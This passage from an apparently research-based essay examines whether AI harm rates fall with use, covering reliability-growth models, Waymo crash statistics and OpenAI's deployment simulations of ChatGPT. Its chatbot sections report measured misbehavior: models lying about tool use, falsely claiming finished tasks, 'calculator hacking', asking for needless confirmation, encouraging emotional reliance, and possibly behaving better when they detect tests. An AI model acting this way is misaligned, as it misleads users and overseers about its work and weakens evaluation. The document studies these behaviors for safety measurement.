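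A failure can be rare because few people make the request that triggers it, or because the model usually answers a common request safely and only occasionally gives a harmful answer. A laboratory can find the second kind without users by repeating the same request many times. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% got at least one harmful answer.

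That 74% depends on the accuracy of the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. This judge probably made fewer such errors, since it reported harmful answers to only 18% of the requests given to another model, Olmo-3-7B.

Repeating requests thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

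Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had already found a way to forecast a model's behavior on untested requests. They measured how likely each request in a small set was to produce a harmful answer, and how the highest of these probabilities rose as the set grew. From 900 requests they forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method works only if the test requests resemble the later ones. Such sampling can therefore replace much of the volume needed to measure a known kind of harm, but real users remain the better source of requests the developer would never have thought of.

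### How harm adds up while the rate falls

Users run the risk of harm in every use, including those that nobody examines. To see how the harm accumulates, suppose that the harm rate follows the simple learning curve for surgeons, *a* × *n*⁻ᵇ. Adding up the harm from the first use to the *n*th gives approximately

accumulated harm = *a* × *n*¹⁻ᵇ ÷ (1 − *b*), if *b* is below 1

With *b* = 0.3, a tenfold increase in use cuts the harm rate roughly in half (10^−0.3 ≈ 0.5) but multiplies accumulated harm by about five (10^0.7 ≈ 5). If learning is faster, with *b* = 0.8, the same increase in use raises accumulated harm by only about 60%.

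If *b* is exactly 1, each tenfold increase in use adds the same number of harms as the one before. Total harm approaches a limit only if *b* is above 1 and every harm is preventable. If some harms can't be prevented, the harm rate has a floor, *c*, and these harms add *c* × *n* to the total. That amount grows in proportion to use, however fast the developer learns.

The value of *b* depends partly on how many rare faults the system has. If the developer repairs each fault perfectly after it first causes a failure, the number of failures so far equals the number of faults found. If a system has ten faults at each level of rarity, with each level ten times rarer than the one before, it will have about ten more failures each time total use grows tenfold, which corresponds to *b* = 1. For *b* to be 0.3, each level must have about five times as many faults as the one before. A developer with such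 a system could repair every fault as soon as it was found and still see the harm rate fall slowly.

This calculation also assumes that the developer examines the same share of conversations as use grows. If use grows tenfold and the developer still examines the same number of conversations each month, it learns no faster, while its users suffer ten times as much harm.

### Reliability-growth models

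Software engineers have long fitted curves like these to failure records. They run a program until it fails, try to repair the fault behind the failure, and run it again. A *reliability-growth model* uses the times between failures to estimate how reliable the program is now and how reliable it will become.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give an example from tests of a command and control system. The 40th failure came after 6,380 units of running time, when the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. The 130th came after 74,364 units, when the estimate was 1,054. Running time had increased nearly twelvefold, total failures a little more than threefold, and the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. These figures fit a learning curve with *b* of about 0.5, where ten times as much use produces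 roughly three times as many failures.

Littlewood and Strigini attributed the diminishing returns to the order in which faults appear. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them prevents fewer failures. They cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Wide use still helps find such faults, since 5,000 computers running the program all year would trigger each one about once.

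Reliability-growth models often give different predictions from the same data. Zhao and colleagues applied eight of them to 51 months of road tests of Waymo's driverless cars. The data included 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over from the car. Most of the models' predictions were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After correction for past errors, the more accurate models predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Such estimates are useful for planning tests, but the researchers warned that fewer disengagements do not necessarily mean safer cars.

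Such models are even less suited to proving that serious failures are extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. With one common way of representing that ignorance,

chance of surviving a further time *t* = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. Aviation rules commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years on a single computer, to give it even odds of lasting another billion. An observer who starts with strong evidence of safety needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence and not from the test.

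In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two researchers still thought this was basically right. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since the feasible amount of testing differs between systems and grows as technology improves. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the conclusions depended on whether the simulation was realistic and correctly recognised failures.

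Low failure rates are easier to demonstrate for a popular chatbot than for an aircraft computer, because the chatbot can accumulate a billion uses in a month. If a developer could reliably screen all of those uses and found no serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failure would be three in a billion. No small developer could show that so quickly. But the developer would have this evidence only after a billion uses, so it could not have justified the release.

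### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the system stays the same between repairs, that people keep using it the same way, that failures are independent and that repairs work. Deployed AI systems often violate all four assumptions.

A new model makes the old record much less informative. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results can support a claim about a vehicle's reliability only if they come from the same version of the software, so each version needs some road testing of its own. Forecasting with a reliability-growth model doesn't solve this problem because, as Zhao and colleagues pointed out, the latest change might have made the car far more dangerous, and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure. A company that replaces its chatbot every three months never has more than three months of direct evidence about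 any version.

The company might answer that its methods have always produced safe models before. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone with no other information, the probability of another success after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After five safe releases, the sixth would therefore still have a one in seven chance of being unsafe. The actual chance is probably higher, because the formula treats every release as a similar task, while developers try to make each model more capable than the last.

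Changes in use can undermine a good record even if the model stays the same. Suppose a chatbot has had a million conversations without a serious failure, but only 1,000 of them were about medicines. The upper bound on the failure rate for conversations about medicines is three in 1,000, not three in a million. If the company starts selling the chatbot to pharmacies, most of the chatbot's record will be irrelevant to the new customers. Attackers also deliberately change their requests when they find out what works.

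Copies of a model share its faults, so many can fail at the same time. For example, two chatbots might each cause one harm a day on average. The first chatbot's failures are unrelated to each other. The second usually does no harm, but on one day in 1,000 some event, such as a misleading news story, makes a thousand copies each cause a harm. The first has practically no chance of getting through 100 days without a harm, while the second has a 90% chance. After 100 harmless days, an analyst who treated every conversation with the second chatbot as independent would conclude that it was extremely safe.

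Adding a different model as a check helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini cited experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Likewise, a request that misleads one chatbot is more likely than an ordinary request to mislead the chatbot that checks the answer.

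Repairs can also introduce new faults. Suppose a repair removes a fault that causes a failure once in 10 million uses, but has a 1% chance of creating one that causes a failure once in 100,000. On average, the repair achieves nothing, because 1% of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 10 million. Early repairs remove common faults and are worth this risk, but later ones remove faults so rare that the risk may outweigh the benefit. Littlewood and Strigini reported evidence that some large systems reach a point where another repair is as likely to make them worse as better. More use won't make these systems more reliable, although more careful repairs might.

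In computer security, even the general trend is uncertain. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding security flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods, despite repairs. That doesn't prove the software failed to improve, but it means a developer should measure reliability growth rather than assume it.

Finally, people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. If a fault has a 1 in 10 million chance per use of causing an irreversible disaster, there is a 63% chance that 10 million uses will cause at least one, and the developer may discover the fault only when that happens. Reducing the harm rate afterwards cannot make up for the disaster. The developer could still learn from use in time if there were many near misses for each disaster and somebody was examining them.

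## Driverless cars: crashes per mile as miles accumulate

Driverless cars have the best public records of use and harm of any AI application. Companies that run them in the United States must report their crashes to the federal government. One of them, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel, so anyone can calculate its crashes per mile.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its main safety measure is the number of crashes with any reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault. The human benchmark is the rate of such crashes for human-driven cars on similar roads in the same areas.

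*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) provides the earliest figures, covering the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Its follow-up, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles, and its summary gives reductions for particular kinds of crash. The later rows come from the safety page that Waymo updates every few months.

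| Driverless miles (millions) | Up to | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | October 2023 | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% | – |
| 56.7 | January 2025 | – | – | – | 96% |
| 127.2 | September 2025 | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% | 96% |
| 170.7 | December 2025 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% | 96% |
| 220.6 | March 2026 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 96% |
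| 271.3 | June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 96% |

Total mileage grew nearly fortyfold, and the reduction stayed a little above 80%. Every row includes all the miles in the rows above it, so a recent improvement would barely move the average. The steady figure therefore doesn't establish that Waymo reached a plateau almost immediately.

The top row also rests on only three crashes (a rate of 0.41 per million miles over 7.1 million miles), so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.09 to 1.2. Later papers cite the same study as finding an 80% reduction, which would mean four crashes. Three or four crashes are too few to show whether the cars were better or worse in 2023 than they are now.

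### Are they safer than people?

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers reviewed the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other operators filed from 2021 to 2024. They excluded about a quarter of the reports, including duplicates, crashes away from public roads, crashes with the automation switched off and events that weren't crashes.

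That left 736 crashes, most of them trivial. Until 2025 an operator had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, which few people would report to the police. The researchers judged from each report whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and kept the 22% that met this test. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them while driverless. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

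The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied much more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. The San Francisco result is surprising because Waymo reports a reduction of about 90% in injury crashes there, the largest of any city. The difference is probably partly because IIHS counted crashes that only damaged property. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

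The result also depends on the researchers' judgment of what a reasonable person would report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test to the same kind of reports. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its 68% advantage would shrink to about 60%. Other differences in reporting make Waymo look worse than it is. People fail to report around half of all crashes, while operators risk penalties if they leave one out. A light knock can also break a robotaxi's expensive sensors, pushing the damage over the reporting threshold.

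Waymo's injury comparison also has weaknesses that may make its cars look safer than they are. The company raises the human benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. Without that adjustment, the latest benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

Robotaxis are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car, 44% of those involving a driverless car with a passenger, and 66% of those involving a human-driven car. The lack of passengers thus accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo reasonably responds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the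 car, and that its cars are in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

Across 25 million miles, Waymo's cars produced 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the newness of Waymo's cars doesn't fully explain the advantage.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths, so it doesn't yet publish one separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need for such a comparison if it had no deaths. The latest figures imply that Waymo's cars have had three crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, while human drivers would have had about 58.

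Waymo's cars are therefore very likely safer per mile than the average human driver on the ordinary streets of the cities they serve. None of these corrections is large enough to eliminate the advantage. The comparison provides little evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in those cities, or on freeways, which the benchmark excludes. The average driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers.

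More driverless miles will reduce injuries, even if the cars never improve, as long as they replace enough human driving. At the latest rates, robotaxis cause about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so they reduce the total number of these crashes if each robotaxi mile replaces more than about 0.18 miles of human driving.

### How the benchmark moved

The human benchmark in Waymo's reports rose about 40% in two years, from 2.80 in the first study to 3.97 in the September 2025 figures. Much of the increase came from changes in method, which Waymo (2025) documents in its release notes. In October 2024 the company began adjusting the benchmark to reflect where in each city its cars drive. It also started reading crash reports by hand to find injuries of unknown severity, which it had previously left out. That change raised Waymo's own injury count.

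Both changes made the comparison fairer, but they also helped keep the percentage steady. Against the original benchmark of 2.80, the September 2025 rate would have been a 74% reduction, and the cars would have seemed to be getting worse. The first study therefore shouldn't be used as the starting point for a trend.

The later reports are more comparable. In June 2025 the government stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes without injuries, so Waymo dropped its comparison of all crashes. This change should not have affected the data on injury and airbag crashes, which companies still had to report.

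### Why operators can't be ranked by mileage

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. We therefore can't compare high-mileage companies with low-mileage ones, as we would compare busy hospitals with quiet ones. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, but without Cruise's mileage it couldn't say whether 50 was good or bad.

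Cruise, a General Motors company, expanded quickly in California. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces its first appearance in the public record to a June 2022 collision in San Francisco that injured several people. Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. That single failure ended the expansion before the company could show what it had learned.

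Cruise's departure also makes any industry-wide trend harder to interpret. If Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo, its exit would have lowered the average crash rate even if no car had become safer. Surgical learning curves have the same problem when weak surgeons stop performing a procedure after only a few cases.

Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance software, many times Waymo's driverless total. If mileage mattered most, Tesla's robotaxis should be far safer than Waymo's. The crash rate on the customers' miles measures the software and the driver together, because a person supervises the software and is supposed to take over when it makes a mistake. The rate may be low because drivers catch the errors, or high because they get bored and stop watching, which IIHS warns is a danger of partial automation.

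A fair comparison would be between Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis on similar streets, with no one ready to intervene. Outsiders can't calculate a comparable crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis unless Tesla publishes the matching driverless miles. The companies also use different sensors, with Tesla relying on cameras while Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Even with those miles, a difference in crash rates could come from the hardware, the software, the choice of streets or the amount of experience, and two companies are far too few to separate these effects.

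Operators also fill in crash reports differently. According to Jang, Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects only the reports marked "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other operators combined. Including remote operators raises the total to 576, but a human may have been driving some of those cars remotely.

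Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because fleet operators send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159.

Crash rates can be wrong even for Waymo when researchers have to estimate its mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) calculated rates for June 2025 to April 2026 by dividing Waymo's total mileage among cities according to their past shares. Austin had the highest rate, at 10.15 reported crashes per million miles, compared with 2.90 in Phoenix. But Waymo was growing unusually fast in Austin. By its own figures, it drove 9.5 million miles there in six of those months, more than the 7.3 million the paper allotted for the whole period, so the true rate was below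 8.

### The trend in California

Abraham and colleagues instead followed crashes per mile over time, using California's records of autonomous test miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Over four years that would be a fall of about 1.1, which is large compared with the average rate of 1.67. But if the rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.274).

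The miles and incidents also cover different areas. The 23.4 million miles were driven in California, but the 39 incidents came from several jurisdictions. If companies expanded their testing outside California, for example, the number of incidents could rise without any change in the miles. The incidents also came from a database of media reports, which followed California's official collision counts only very loosely.

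The researchers concluded that growing use explained the number of incidents, not growing danger per mile. Their data fit that conclusion, but also fit no change in safety or a modest deterioration. Dividing the state's mandatory collision reports by the same miles would be a better test, although Cruise's exit near the end of the period would still make the result hard to interpret.

### Comparing Waymo with itself

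Waymo's records are better suited to the question. The company usually pools all its miles because dividing them into periods leaves fewer crashes in each, and it acknowledges that shorter periods will be worth studying as mileage grows. Its successive updates already allow a rough comparison of periods. Each update implies a total number of injury crashes, so subtracting one update's totals from the next gives the injury crashes and miles in between.

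For the four cities in the September 2025 figures, the rate up to that point was 0.74 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's later updates give rates of 0.64 for the last quarter of 2025, 0.65 for the first quarter of 2026 and 0.53 for the second. These rates exclude Atlanta because Waymo added all its past miles there at once. They suggest an improvement that the cumulative average does not show. But the second quarter of 2026 had only 25 injury crashes, and a true rate anywhere between 0.34 and 0.78 could easily have produced that number.

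Combining the last three quarters gives enough crashes to compare each city with itself, as researchers did with hospitals.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 | Human benchmark, to September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.53 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| San Francisco | 0.88 | 0.48 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
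| Austin | 0.63 | 0.48 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Waymo's injury crash rate per mile fell in all four cities. If the rate in each city had stayed the same, Waymo would have had about 106 injury crashes in the later period. It had 82, which is 23% fewer, but with so few crashes the true change in the rate could be anything from a 43% fall to a 5% rise.

Most of the improvement came from San Francisco, where the human benchmark also fell sharply. Waymo had extended its service there to more of the Bay Area, and the new miles seem to have been in places where people crash less. Adjusting for the change in each city's benchmark shrinks the improvement to about 14%, with a range from a 37% fall to a 19% rise. The figures for the later period would also be wrong if Waymo revised old crashes or recalculated the benchmark for old miles between updates.

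The benchmark also shows that, judged by how often people crash, the later miles in the original four cities were easier on average than the earlier ones. This casts doubt on the explanation that the record stayed flat because Waymo sent the cars to harder places as they learned. In June, Waymo (2026) stressed that its results had held up despite new airport services, a larger Bay Area zone and the addition of Atlanta. An airport may well be hard for a driverless car in ways that human crash rates don't capture.

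A different version of this explanation has a little more support. Los Angeles, where Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest, accounted for 20% of the four cities' miles up to September 2025 and 31% afterwards. This shift reduced Waymo's overall advantage and hid part of any improvement within each city.

More serious crashes are useful here because they are harder to overlook or reclassify. In the four cities, 39 crashes set off an airbag in the first 127 million miles, and another 39 in the next 136 million. The rate barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.29 per million miles.

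Crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody went from three in the earlier period to none in the later one, which is more encouraging but only weak evidence that the risk fell. If the risk had stayed the same, all three would have happened in the earlier period about 11% of the time. Waymo also counts such a crash only once it has the police report, so a recent one may still be missing from the count.

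### What is left to prevent

The crashes that remain help explain a flat rate. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. They had also been in 88 rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169.

In most such crashes, somebody else drives into the robotaxi. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Waymo can't do much about a driver who isn't looking, but it may be able to prevent some of these crashes by learning to make its cars brake more gently, because a car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit.

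If this explains the plateau, the rate of other crashes should have kept falling. It fell from 0.39 to 0.31 per million miles once Atlanta is included, but there were just 50 of these crashes before and 45 after, so the drop could also be due to chance.

The record fits less well with a steep learning curve that began with the first driverless mile. If the injury rate had fallen by 20% with each doubling of driverless miles, like the hypothetical surgeon's complication rate, about 13 of Waymo's 94 injury crashes by September 2025 would have happened in the first 7.1 million miles. Waymo had three or four in those miles. The same curve predicts about 60 crashes in the four cities between September 2025 and June 2026, but there were 82.

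But before the first driverless mile, Waymo had already driven its cars for years with people supervising them, and had tested them in simulation. It also requires each new version to pass a safety review before carrying passengers. If the company did most of its learning before it removed the driver, we would expect the harm rate to start low and then change little. Waymo would still have learned from use, but mostly from use that put fewer people at risk.

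In its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a larger reduction than in Phoenix, where it had driven 15 times as far. Surgeons often have to relearn when they change hospital or technique, but Waymo could use the same software in a new city. Local mileage is therefore a poor guide to safety, and the Atlanta results suggest that improvements from driving elsewhere carried over.

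Whether the added miles made the cars safer is uncertain. The best estimate is that safety has improved slightly since September 2025, but there could easily have been no improvement. Even a clear fall in the crash rate would not prove that the miles caused it, because Waymo changed its software and vehicles over the same months. Crash reports include the software version, but Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by version, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell when a new version arrived or while the same version accumulated miles.

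## Chatbots: failure rates measured in real conversations

Most bad answers from a chatbot leave no trace outside the conversation, so nobody can count them the way police and insurers count crashes. Somebody has to read a sample of conversations and decide which answers were bad. Developers hold the conversations and do most of this grading. Unlike car companies, they can give two models exactly the same conversation and compare the answers.

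### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses this advantage in deployment simulation, the method behind Williams and colleagues' forecasts. The researchers took ChatGPT users' conversations with the previous model, picked a user's message at random and deleted everything after it. The new model then answered that message, and another model graded the answer for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of content OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. After the release, the researchers graded a sample of the new model's real answers in the same way and compared the misbehavior rates with those from the simulation.

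The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release and revised them in April after improving the simulation. The model was already public by then, but they looked at the real rates only after finishing the revision.

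The sample left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who had not let OpenAI train on their data. People who want to hide what they are doing may prefer temporary chats, so the rates could understate deliberate misuse.

Another benefit of real conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of items in each conventional test they tried.

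### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's older method is to test each model on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on forbidden content whose real rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the older method did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

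Extremist content accounts for much of that gap. Every model had a perfect score on the older extremism test, so the test predicted no change at any of the three releases. The researchers counted these predictions as three errors. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the older tests in seven.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

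| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

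The simulation predicted the threefold increase in lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted a slight drop in encouragement of emotional reliance, which more than doubled, and it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was based on about three cases in 200,000 conversations. The real rate would have produced about 70, so chance can't explain the error. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and they think better engineering can reduce those differences.

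Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better, and the median error calculated from the published rates was about 1.5-fold for both methods. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors the simulation because it includes only behaviors for which assuming no change is bound to be wrong, and nobody knows before a release which those will be. Still, the forecast about lying is the kind of warning a developer needs, and the previous model's rate could not have provided it.

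The simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehavior nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misbehavior they knew of in ChatGPT over this period, so this is weak evidence about whether the audit would catch something rarer.

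### Did the rates fall from one model to the next?

The same study contains the rates at which four successive models produced nine kinds of forbidden content in real conversations, per 100,000 answers.

| Forbidden content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
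| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Six of the nine rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5. Their sum rose 41%, from 195 to 274 per 100,000, although an answer that falls into two categories counts twice. ChatGPT's cumulative volume grew throughout these seven months, so most of these rates should have fallen if more use lowers the harm rate.

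The three rates that did fall are among the most important, because they cover practical help with crime and unsafe answers about self-harm. Together they dropped by 57%, while the other six roughly doubled. OpenAI may have focused on these dangers or relaxed its models' limits on offensive language. Whether the models became safer overall depends on how much worse one thinks it is to help someone commit a crime than to write something hateful.

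Of the 20 behaviors, 13 became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and 7 became less common. Williams and colleagues noted that many of the changes were small. Nine of the rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the rates of hiding uncertainty and misrepresenting finished work each rose by only about 1%.

Case mix complicates these comparisons, as it does for hospitals. The simulations help because they hold the conversations fixed while the model changes. In the simulations, the new model produced the nine kinds of forbidden content at a rate 9% higher than the old one at the first release, 31% lower at the second and 6% lower at the third. Compounded, these changes amount to a fall of about 30%, while the rate in real conversations rose by 41% over the same releases.

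Sexual content accounts for a large part of the difference. GPT-5.2 produced it in about 38 of every 100,000 answers when it continued users' conversations with GPT-5.1, but in about 100 when it continued conversations from its own release. Users may have begun to ask for different things, and the model's earlier answers may have let conversations go further before the answer that the researchers replayed. Errors in the simulation probably contributed too, so it is unclear whether the models improved, and the rates in real conversations are a poor guide to this.

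The grader's errors can also distort the results. When a behavior is rare, false alarms can make up much of its measured rate. If a new model's style triggers slightly more false alarms, the measured rate will rise even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. OpenAI has acknowledged such a problem with invented facts, one of the most common behaviors in the study. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, the company suggested that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms.

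### What private traffic adds

If wide use gives a developer an advantage, part of it should come from having conversations that nobody else can see. Williams and colleagues tested this by repeating their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats.

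Forecasts of a model's failure rates were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent private conversations, and by 2.44 when based on WildChat, a free public collection of conversations that are two or three years old. If a behavior occurs 20 times in 100,000 answers, a typical error would produce a forecast of about 11 or 35 from the private data, and about 8 or 49 from WildChat. Private traffic therefore helps, but a company with no users could still get a rough idea of its model's failure rates from WildChat.

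WildChat was less useful for comparing models, which a developer needs to do when deciding on a release. Results on WildChat correctly showed which of two OpenAI models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined where the public data failed in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. The forecasts were worst for six behaviors involving tool use and long tasks, which people seldom asked of chatbots in 2023. The researchers reported errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all the dishonest behaviors, but it makes sense that old chats would predict new kinds of use poorly.

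They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers. Eleven of these models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models with invented conversations, and the two rankings of those eleven were almost identical. An OpenAI model did the grading and may have favored other OpenAI models. Even so, outsiders can use public conversations to compare developers without access to private records.

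The comparison between 1.75 and 2.44 can't show whether recency matters more than quantity, because the private conversations were newer than WildChat, came from the same product as the conversations being forecast, and were sampled in larger numbers (about 200,000 for each earlier model, compared with 100,000 from WildChat). Separating these effects would require repeating the forecasts with old private conversations or with private samples of different sizes.

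Other results from the study suggest that more conversations would have done little to improve the forecasts for common behaviors. The forecast for invented facts rested on about 250 cases, enough to limit the error due to chance to about 12%, yet the real rate was 2.5 times the forecast. Ten times as many conversations would have reduced the chance error but left the forecast about as wrong. Recency may matter more, because rates typically varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues concluded that they should perhaps have used only the latest conversations. They also warned that OpenAI had changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, which could account for some of the variation.

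Quantity does matter for rare behaviors, as the rule of three implies. OpenAI said in its summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that it could not expect to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A service with 10 million conversations a month could collect that many messages in less than a day, so ChatGPT's far greater volume gives OpenAI little advantage in measuring behaviors that occur more often than once in 200,000 messages.

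### Suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance

Some of the most serious failures occur in conversations with people in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle such conversations better, with help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common these conversations were and how much the answers had improved. The table's "reduction" columns give the fall in answers that did not meet OpenAI's standards.

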